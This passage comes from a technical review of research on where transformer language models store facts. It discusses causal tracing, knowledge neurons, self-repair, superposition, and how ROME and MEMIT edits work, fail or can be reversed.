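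The count of layers may also be too low, because the test only checks whether the right answer still ranks first. If a layer supplies a fifth of the support for "German" and the other four-fifths are enough, skipping that layer won't change the top answer, even though the layer may contain part of the fact.

Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vector at the end of the path is enough by itself. They gave it to all higher layers and replaced the subject's vectors at the lower layers with counterfactual ones. LLaMA then answered incorrectly in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56.05 percent, so in roughly half of all cases later tokens also depended on the subject's vectors at earlier points on the path. The final vector was still necessary, since replacing it and everything above it with counterfactual vectors changed the answer more than 99 percent of the time.

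### Why a needed layer may not store the fact

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge across several layers, but their experiment does not quite show this. They list three things that a layer on the path might do, and only the first involves storing the fact: extract part of the answer from its weights, prepare the subject's vector so that another layer can do so, or convert the extracted information into a form that later tokens can read.

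Suppose layer 3 combines "Angela" and "Merkel" into a representation of one person, and layer 4 holds everything the model has learned about her. Both layers would be on the path, but only layer 4 would store her mother tongue. This is a serious possibility for LLaMA because its paths often end around layer 5, and early layers are known to assemble names.

In an additional experiment, Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes, an existing method that inserts a hidden vector into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model can write out the name the vector stands for. They applied it along the paths and recovered the full name in only 12.9 percent of cases for LLaMA and 9.1 percent for Qwen. The answer often seems to become available without the name being explicit at any stage, although the vector could identify the person in a form that Patchscopes does not detect.

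The experiment also tests whole layers, attention and MLP together, whereas ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights. Most of the prompts mention the relation before the subject, so the model can already use the words "mother tongue" when it processes the subject's tokens. Some of the needed layers may therefore be combining the relation with the name.

A more recent finding suggests that a layer may also be needed to correct the one before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. If layers simply built on one another, their contributions should point in similar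 or unrelated directions. Layers further apart did not show this cancellation.

To check that this was a response to the previous layer, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest that layers add candidate features and that the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. A layer could then be necessary for recalling a fact because it removes unsuitable features added by the layer before it. The effect is absent in GPT-2, one of the models on which Meng and colleagues developed ROME, so results from older models about how layers work together may not apply to newer ones.

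### Alternative paths and self-repair

Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative paths by repeating the search without requiring the path to end by the layer they had found with lock. This produced a different path for about four-fifths of the facts in both models. The alternatives were longer and ended much deeper in the network. For about a third of the prompts, joining the early part of one path to the later part of the other still gave the right answer. The greedy search doesn't try every combination, so there are probably more such paths.

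Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these paths in a normal run and that the paths could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". One of their checks adds to this doubt, because it shows that the location of an alternative path depends partly on how the experimenter disrupts the model. When they held the subject's own vector constant across the skipped layers, instead of filling those layers with vectors for Bill Gates, the original paths hardly changed, but the average end of the alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen.

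The same problem arose in earlier work on self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last token of each prompt with outputs from other prompts. They measured every other layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer before and after the replacement.

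When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer this way, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 percent of the lost score. The model could not have learned to compensate from having parts randomly switched off during training, because its training did not include that technique.

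Self-repair makes it harder to interpret experiments that switch components off. When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the right answer kept most of its probability. Other components may have been supporting the answer all along, but some of that support could have appeared only in response to the damage. McGrath and colleagues mainly studied attention at the end of the prompt, so their result doesn't show that MLP layers at the subject's name behave the same way. It does show that what a model can do after an intervention is a poor guide to what it normally does.

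### One answer from several components

Even in a normal run, the answer need not come from a single component. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how the language model Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component at the last token raised the score of each possible answer.

Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution. Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) read the subject and raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read the relation and raise the scores of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". A third group does both, and the MLP layers at the last token also raise the scores of many countries. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Chughtai and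 colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracting 1.5, so that the total is positive only if both are true.

The components work independently enough that some also promote irrelevant answers. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that extracts sports still raises the score for "basketball". The evidence comes from a small, handwritten dataset, though Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

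This is evidence that the answer is distributed, which is weaker than evidence that the stored fact is distributed. Chughtai and colleagues accept that early MLP layers add facts about the Colosseum at its last token, and they study what happens afterward. An attention head that raises the scores of all countries stores nothing about the Colosseum. Yet a method that measures components by their effect on "Italy" would count that head as important to the fact. Guo and colleagues raised this objection to output tracing.

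### Different wordings, different neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called the thesis that a few MLP neurons store a fact "at best, an oversimplification". They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found that it worked just as well. In BERT, one neuron stood out for the plural words "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". Setting such neurons to zero changed the probabilities of many related words, but reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Finding a few influential neurons therefore does not show that they store a piece of knowledge or decide the answer.

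Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME edits carry over to statements that mean the same thing. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and "Ottawa is the capital of" with a phrase about Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but still a dentist for "my tooth pain".

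The failure with Canada is unsurprising because Meng and colleagues had already said that the two word orders need separate edits. The mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues describe also runs in only one direction, from the Colosseum to Italy. Still, these examples show that what a person would call one fact can correspond to several associations in the model, and an edit may change only one of them.

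Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how much the neurons for a fact vary between wordings. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons that scored highly across many wordings, which by design removes most of this variation. Chen and colleagues located neurons separately for each wording and calculated

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}} .$$

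The test used three methods of locating neurons. In LLaMA 3 8B, 77 percent of the facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three methods, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA 2 7B and 42 percent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on where the threshold is set, so the scores themselves are more informative. In LLaMA 3, the average score was about 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and only 0.16 to 0.19 for the consistent ones, which means that even facts that passed the test shared few neurons across wordings.

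Chen and colleagues tested whether low consistency could mean only that the methods for finding neurons are noisy. They erased facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3, erasing the neurons for one wording scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled.

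Noise alone would not easily explain why erasure carried over to other wordings for one group and not for the other. Chen and colleagues instead propose "query localization", in which neurons are tied to a particular wording of the question and attention selects among them. But erasure did not work well even for the original wording, so these neurons are at most part of what produces the answer.

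The difference grows when the task changes as well as the wording. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 throughout its training with open questions, multiple choice, true-or-false statements and other formats. If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that had learned the fact in one format should also get it right in any other format it had already mastered. The model failed to do so in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test. The 32-billion-parameter version gave a similar result.

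Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each combination of fact and format in four other models. They trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal would spoil the answer in one format without affecting other formats or other facts. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the intended combination by 29 to 89 percent, and on other combinations by no more than 8 percent.

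The training rewarded masks that left the other formats intact, so it would have avoided any components that all formats share. The experiment shows that part of a fact's support is specific to the format, but not how large the shared part is. The training results suggest that the shared part alone is often not enough for the model to answer.

### How far a fact is spread

A fact can be spread over several layers without being spread evenly over the whole network. Hochman and colleagues found that on average the subject needed no processing after roughly the first sixth of LLaMA's layers and the first quarter of Qwen's. This fits Meng and colleagues' account, in which recall begins at the last token of the subject's name in early-to-middle MLP layers. That account is still common. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes factual knowledge as localized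 particularly in mid-layer MLPs, and *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) adds that attention layers may encode some of it too.

The best recent evidence for a narrow location concerns the subjects of facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single MLP neurons that respond to one person or place across many prompts. They picked the most consistent neuron for each of 200 well-known names. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99 percent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The same neuron usually responded when they misspelled the name, abbreviated it or wrote it in another language.

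Many of these neurons also affected the answers. For 131 of the 200 names, reversing the sign of the neuron's activation damaged recall about that subject but left recall about others nearly intact. Yona and colleagues then replaced names with "X", gave "X" the average vector of many subjects, and switched on the neurons for the missing subject. On 109 questions the model could answer when given the name, this returned the right answer to its top five predictions 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on neurons for a different subject. Switching on a single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 subjects.

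These numbers are somewhat optimistic because Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each subject. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models they tested, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Even the strongest result is compatible with the paths that Hochman and colleagues found. The neuron for Barack Obama identifies him to later layers as the subject of the prompt, but those layers may still have to supply his wife's name. The same neuron is used for every fact about him, so changing it to correct one fact would risk changing the others.

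## Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

ROME changes a single layer and nearly always gets the new answer on the edited prompt. This is surprising if a typical fact depends on five to seven layers, because much of the old fact should remain in the unedited layers and make the edit fail. Much of ROME's success comes from how it searches for the new value. Every other layer runs as usual during the search, so ROME looks for a vector that outweighs any support those layers give to the old answer, "Seattle".

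That does not explain why an edit can work at almost any layer, or what happens to the old fact. Researchers' explanations mostly concern different parts of the process, so more than one can be right.

### Outweighing the other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can decide the answer. If six layers each add one unit of support for "Seattle" and a seventh adds ten units for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", whether the seventh layer is below or above the other six.

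Hase and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that information can enter the residual stream at any layer and have the same effect, though they leave the question to future work. Swapping a transformer's layers seriously damages the model, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Hochman and colleagues' proposal, that edits act on a processing step the answer needs, would avoid this difficulty.

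ROME's failure at the last layer of GPT-J fits the override hypothesis if we add the condition that later layers must be able to pass the new value on. The subject's name usually ends before the prompt does, so attention has to carry the new value from the name to the final token. No attention layer comes after the last MLP layer, so a value added to the name's position in that layer never reaches the answer.

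The override hypothesis predicts that an edited layer will contribute far more to the answer than it did before. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured how much each layer directly adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added 0.13 to the old answer's score before the edit and 4.55 to the new answer's score after it, about 35 times as much. In a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and most of the difference appeared in attention layers much higher up. The hypothesis therefore fits the GPT-2 XL result better than the Llama result.

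### Directions the layer normally ignores

The override hypothesis doesn't explain how a layer that stores nothing about the Space Needle can respond to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a mechanism based on the shape of the down-projection matrix.

In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns a hidden vector of 3,072 numbers into an output of 768, so at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. These directions span the null space, the set of vectors $u$ for which $W u = 0$. The hidden vector affects the rest of the model only through this matrix, so adding a null-space vector to it changes nothing downstream. But hidden vectors for different subjects may still differ in those directions. The layer can therefore carry information that identifies the Space Needle but has no effect on the model's output.

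Makelov and colleagues call directions in the null space causally disconnected. They call a direction dormant if it could change the output but hardly varies across the prompts in question. Their main finding is that an intervention can combine the two, and they illustrate it with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

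The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is zero for every input, so only the third passes the input on. Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, and replace the first hidden vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the second's. The first hidden vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input had changed, although the intervention left the third neuron untouched. This happens because the first neuron differs between the two runs, and the edit transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which does affect the output.

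Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in factual recall, using GPT-2 XL. They trained a search procedure to find a single direction in an MLP layer's hidden vector such that copying the component along it from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search found such directions, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the null space. Copying the layer's entire hidden vector also had a negligible effect on the choice between the two answers. A change along one direction could therefore switch the answer even though the layer as trained did little to decide between Paris and Rome.

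### The link to ROME

This bears on editing because a ROME edit has nearly the same form. ROME replaces the down-projection $W$ with $W + a b^{T}$, so for any hidden vector $x$ the layer's output changes by

$$(b^{T} x)\, a .$$

The vector $b$ determines how strongly the edit responds to a hidden vector, and $a$ is what it adds when it responds. Makelov and colleagues compared this with an intervention that leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden vector from $x$ to $x - (v^{T} x)\, v$, where $v$ may have any length. That changes the output by $-(v^{T} x)\, W v$. To imitate a ROME edit, $W v$ has to point along $a$, and $v^{T} x$ has to follow $b^{T} x$ apart from sign and scale. The best choice has the form

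$$v = \alpha W^{+} a + u, \qquad W u = 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $W^{+} a$ is the shortest vector that $W$ maps to $a$. The vector $u$ comes from the null space, so it makes no difference to what the intervention adds. It is free to make the intervention respond to the right subject.

They calculated this vector for a set of CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48, the intervention closely matched ROME on every measure they used, including the rewrite score. When they removed $u$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Since $W u = 0$, removing $u$ did not change the direction of the vector that the intervention added. The intervention must therefore have failed because it no longer responded strongly enough to the subject.

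Conversely, Makelov and colleagues also showed that for any one-direction patch in an MLP layer, there is a rank-one weight edit that produces the same output at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit also acts at all other tokens, but in their tests this made a negligible difference to the predictions.

On this account, an edit can work at any layer whose hidden vector identifies the subject, as long as later layers respond to the vector that the edit adds. Most middle layers should meet both conditions whether or not they store the fact, which would explain why the tracing results of Hase and colleagues barely predicted edit success. If so, one could even edit a layer that had never learned anything. Makelov and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 Small. They replaced an MLP layer's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction that influenced the model's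 choice between two names.

The null-space result does not show that the edited layers lacked the facts. With a fourfold expansion, the null space covers three quarters of the dimensions, so most directions that detect a subject will lie largely within it. An edit would probably depend on the null space even if the layer did store the fact. Makelov and colleagues also judged the edits by the rewrite score and by how much they disturbed the layer's output in general, without testing related facts.

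### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call their result an "interpretability illusion" because a researcher could mistake a pathway that the intervention created for one the model normally uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that hidden vectors naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so even a direction that correctly describes the computation will usually have a component in that matrix's null space.

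Their example is the third neuron of the toy network, which does carry the input. Removing the null-space part of that direction and repeating the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, so the direction fails the test for an illusion. But this result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If that part is rescaled to length one, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the toy network is too small to tell the two apart with the rescaled test.

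Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. In the task with two names, the direction found in the MLP layer closed 46.7 percent of the gap between the two names' scores but reversed the model's choice in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components usually share a task, so a single component that closes half the gap is important.

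*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that such a patch never moves the hidden vector further than the real difference between the two runs, so checking for abnormally large activations would not reveal it.

The dispute matters less for editing than for interpretability. Makelov and colleagues accept that an edit may create a new pathway, but they think it is a mistake to infer from ROME's success that the layer stored the fact. Nothing in the reply by Wu and colleagues supports that inference, since their argument also implies that layers carry information they don't use.

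### One mask that reverses many edits

If an edit adds a new pathway, the old fact may still be in the model. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them, and that different edits do this through the same small set of weights.

Holmov and colleagues tested this with a binary mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights where the mask is one and sets the rest to zero. For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits and trained one mask on all the resulting matrices, so that it could not specialize in undoing a single edit. The mask's entries could take any value between 0 and 1 during training and were rounded afterward. The training objective had three parts: the old answer had to become more probable than the new one by a fixed margin, the mask should remove at most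 10 percent of the weights, and the model's predictions had to stay close to those of the unedited model.

For MEMIT, 1,000 facts were edited at once, and only the last of the edited layers was masked. The table gives the share of edits reversed, meaning that the old answer was again more probable than the new one. Without a mask, at most 7.2 percent of edits were reversed, and usually almost none were. Perplexity is listed for the original, edited and masked models, in that order.

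| Method and model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Reversed, training edits | Reversed, new edits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
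| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask could have learned which answers are common for each relation. But when Holmov and colleagues applied the ROME masks to ten other relations, they still reversed 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama. A mask trained on other kinds of facts cannot supply the right answer for each new subject, so this is good evidence that the edits left that information in the model.

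Recovering the old fact after a ROME edit shows that the information survived, but not that it survived in other layers. ROME adds its update to the existing matrix, so anything the layer stored about the fact is still part of the sum. Subtracting the update would restore the original model exactly, even if the edited layer had held the entire fact.

The mask also removes whole weights, including the part that was there before the edit, so it does not simply undo the edit. The edit had barely changed most of these weights. In GPT-2 XL, the average change at the masked positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The MEMIT result is also hard to explain as simple removal of the edit, because masking a few percent of the weights in one layer reversed about three quarters of the new edits, even though MEMIT spreads its update over several layers. The mask may partly work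 by disrupting the layer in a way that counteracts a typical edit.

### What the mask does to attention

To see how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues compared how much the attention and MLP layers contributed to the answer's score. After an edit, the attention layers above the edited layer added much more to the new answer than they had added to the old one in the original model. In Llama, this increase was concentrated in layers 19 to 21 for ROME. The MLP layers above the edit followed broadly similar patterns for both answers. Applying the mask lowered the attention contributions toward their original level and had little effect on most MLP layers.

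Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed through "overattention", in which a strong signal from the edited layer dominates the later attention layers and keeps the old fact from reaching the output. If so, an edit should fail when its signal can't build up this way. They tested this by keeping the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

They conclude from this that the masked weights are necessary for editing. But more than a third of the edits still succeeded, so ROME must often work without those weights. They also report no comparison with a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the drop comes from disabling any tenth of the layer. They ran this test only on ROME.

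The attention result has a simpler interpretation. Meng and colleagues propose that attention ordinarily copies the subject's properties to the end of the prompt. If so, a stronger signal at the subject's name will produce a stronger signal at the answer, even if attention works exactly as before. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers added to the score. That contribution depends on both how much the layers attend to the subject and the information there, so it can increase without the model attending to the subject more.

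### When the old answer returns

If old facts survive an edit, some prompts should bring them back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In the paper's example, an edited Llama 3 8B correctly completes "The President of the United States is" with the new president. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the same prompt, the model answers "Joe Biden".

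They used three kinds of preceding text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. In Llama 3 8B, the Wikipedia summary brought back the old answer in 55 percent of their CounterFact test cases after ROME, 53 percent after MEMIT and 73 percent after AlphaEdit. The questions brought it back in 35 to 38 percent of cases. All three methods had scored 100 percent on the plain prompts. The larger Qwen2.5 14B did no better, with the old answer returning in 66 to 79 percent of cases after MEMIT, depending on the preceding text.

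Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, and keeping the cases in which the old answer came back. These percentages therefore show how often an edit fails on examples chosen because some edit had already failed on them, not how often edits fail in general.

To find out how extra text brings back the old answer after an edit, researchers ran the edited model on the plain prompt and then on the prompt with the extra text. They replaced one hidden vector in the plain run with the vector from the other run at the same token and layer. Replacing a vector in the earlier layers at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less probable but did not put the old answer ahead, whereas replacing one in the later layers at the last token of the prompt did. In the runs with the extra text, the old answer also ranked below the new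 one at the subject's name throughout the early layers. The extra text therefore seems to weaken the edit at the subject's name, while the old answer seems to return later, at the end of the prompt.

Attention appears to carry the old answer into the last token's vector. When Xie and colleagues set the output of selected late attention layers to zero, replacing that vector no longer put the old answer ahead. They then switched off only the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer. In Llama 3 after ROME edits, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 percent. These heads matter, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one without them.

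This does not prove that the old fact survived, because the repeated answers and the questions contain the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary normally will too. An attention head could copy "Joe Biden" from the question without using anything the model had learned about presidents. Copying would also fit the finding that the old answer does not build up at the subject's name. A useful control would mention a name that had never been the model's answer and count how often the model repeats it, but Xie and colleagues do not report one.

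They did find a similar pattern in a small unlearning experiment on 50 prompts, which used an optimized string of characters to bring the facts back. Late attention heads again promoted the original answer. This makes simple copying less likely to be the full explanation, although an optimized string may force an answer that the model would not otherwise give.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

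A successful edit shows that the edited layer can distinguish the subject from others and that later layers will act on what the edited layer adds. Both can be true of a layer that never stored the fact. This weakens the common practice in interpretability research of identifying the component responsible for a behavior and then confirming the finding by changing that component. Hase and colleagues warn that if finding a fact and editing it are different questions, a successful edit does not support a claim about where the fact was stored.

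A successful edit is not evidence against distributed storage, because a strong enough change to one layer can decide the answer even when the fact is spread over six. If storage is distributed, parts of the old fact should remain in the other five layers, where a different question or further training might bring them out. The mask experiments show that old information survives, and the retraining tests by Guo and colleagues suggest the same, but neither establishes which layers it survives in.

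## How changing one fact moves the others that share its weights

Superposition would complicate editing even if every fact were stored in a single layer. The facts in a layer share one down-projection matrix, so changing the value stored for the Space Needle can also change the value returned for the Eiffel Tower. We can use the formulas behind ROME and MEMIT to calculate how much of the change leaks to other facts. Some leakage is unavoidable once a layer handles more keys than its keys have dimensions.

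### Why a network represents more features than it has dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of numbers and then recover it. Each number stands for a feature, such as whether a token refers to a particular person. A matrix $W$ turns the list $x$ into a shorter hidden vector, and its transpose turns that vector back into a list of the original length:

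$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

ReLU is a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. If only feature $i$ is active, with a value of 1, the network's output for another feature $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)$. This should be zero, and it will be if the two directions are orthogonal and the bias is zero. But a hidden vector with two entries allows only two mutually orthogonal directions.

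When most features were active most of the time, the networks represented features without overlap. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

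Sparse features (those that are usually zero) can overlap with little harm, partly because they are rarely active together, so their errors seldom add up. The ReLU also removes many of the remaining errors. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has a dot product of −0.81 with two of the others and 0.31 with the remaining two. The ReLU sets the negative results to zero. A negative bias can remove the positive ones, but it also weakens the true signal, so the network uses slightly longer vectors to compensate. In high-dimensional spaces the errors can be much smaller, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

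Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The amount of overlap depends on how a network is trained. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a similar toy model with 1,000 features and raised or lowered the degree of superposition by changing the weight decay, a training setting that normally penalizes large weights.

Facts seem to be an extreme case of sparsity. Hardly any token in ordinary text completes the name "Space Needle", so a model loses little if the landmark's direction overlaps with others. But sparsity doesn't protect other facts from an edit. While the model runs, the Space Needle can interfere with them only when the text mentions it. An edit to a fact about the Space Needle changes the weights, so its side effects on the Eiffel Tower appear every time the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, even if the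 Space Needle is absent.

### How many facts one matrix can hold

A linear memory like Kohonen's can return arbitrary values exactly only if it stores no more pairs than its keys have dimensions. A language model has an easier task, because the right word only has to score higher than every other word. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how much this helps. They gave each of $N$ inputs and each output a random $d$-dimensional unit vector, and stored the pairs in one matrix as Kohonen did. To recall an answer, they multiplied the matrix by the input's vector and chose the output whose vector had the largest dot product with the result.

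If every input has its own output, this memory very probably recalls all $N$ pairs correctly as long as $N$ is below roughly $d^2$ (the number of weights in the matrix), ignoring logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices and found that the number of pairs the matrices could hold at 99 percent accuracy followed this pattern.

In a rough calculation, the right answer scores about 1. Every other stored pair adds an error equal to the product of two dot products between random vectors in $d$ dimensions. Each dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each error is about $1/d$ and may have either sign. With $N$ pairs, the errors add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, a typical wrong answer scores about 0.1 above or below zero and the highest scores about 0.4, so the right answer still scores highest. With 100,000 pairs, the typical error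 is 0.32, and the highest wrong answer often scores above 1.

If the keys were orthogonal, the same matrix could store only $d$ pairs, so the memory needs overlapping keys to hold so many facts. For an MLP with $m$ hidden neurons, Nichani and colleagues prove a capacity of roughly $md$ facts. In their construction, the nonlinear function in effect raises the overlap between two inputs to a power. If the power is three, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can store the facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, if the part it uses is large enough.

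These theorems show that one layer could hold far more facts than its keys have dimensions. They concern random vectors and describe what weights can store, so they don't show that trained language models come close to the limit. In GPT-2 XL, the keys have 6,400 dimensions and the down-projection has about 10 million weights. Even before an edit, a memory that holds many more than 6,400 facts returns slightly wrong values for most of them. It works because these errors stay small, and an edit adds to them.

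### How ROME changes the matrix

ROME's formula is designed to add as little error as possible. Let $K$ be a matrix whose columns are the stored keys, and $V$ a matrix with the corresponding values. The ROME paper by Meng and colleagues assumes that training has produced the down-projection $W$ that minimizes the total squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. To give the key $k$ a new value $v$, ROME looks for the matrix $W'$ that minimizes the same error on the stored keys, subject to the condition that

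$$W'k = v .$$

At the original minimum, the derivative of the error is zero, which gives $WKK^T = VK^T$. The condition on $k$ adds one term to this equation, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier):

$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^T$, and therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{k^T C^{-1} k} .$$

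Substituting $W'$ into $W'k = v$ gives $\Lambda$. The vector $\Lambda$ points in the direction of the desired change, and $C^{-1}k$ determines how strongly each input triggers it.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula without the assumption about training, by minimizing $\lVert W'K - WK \rVert^2$, the total squared change in the matrix's outputs for the stored keys. On this reading, ROME protects the layer's existing outputs, whether or not they are correct.

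To estimate $C$, Meng and colleagues used 100,000 hidden vectors from Wikipedia text, including all tokens, not just subject names. The formula also requires $C$ to have an inverse. As Gupta and colleagues point out, this takes at least as many independent keys as there are dimensions, or 6,400 for GPT-2 XL.

### The share of an edit that reaches another fact

Suppose ROME changes the value for key $k_i$ by the vector $r = v - Wk_i$. Multiplying the new matrix by a different key $k_j$ shows what happens to another fact:

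$$W'k_j = Wk_j + p(i,j)\, r, \qquad p(i,j) = \frac{k_j \cdot (C^{-1}k_i)}{k_i \cdot (C^{-1}k_i)} .$$

Hu and colleagues derived this overlap coefficient, $p$, and use it to measure superposition between facts. If $p$ is 0.1 for the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, an edit that places the Needle in Paris also shifts the Tower's value by a tenth of the change made to the Needle's value. A negative $p$ shifts the Tower's value in the opposite direction, and a $p$ of zero leaves it unchanged.

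The coefficient resembles a cosine, but it can exceed 1 and may differ depending on which of the two keys is edited. In a one-dimensional memory with keys 1 and 2, for example, editing the value at key 1 changes the value at key 2 by twice the intended amount, while editing the value at key 2 changes the value at key 1 by half the intended amount.

To see what the coefficient measures, one can split $C^{-1}$ into two equal factors and apply one to each key. This gives new vectors $\tilde{k} = C^{-1/2}k$, and the formula becomes

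$$p(i,j) = \frac{\tilde{k}_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j}{\lVert \tilde{k}_i \rVert^2} .$$

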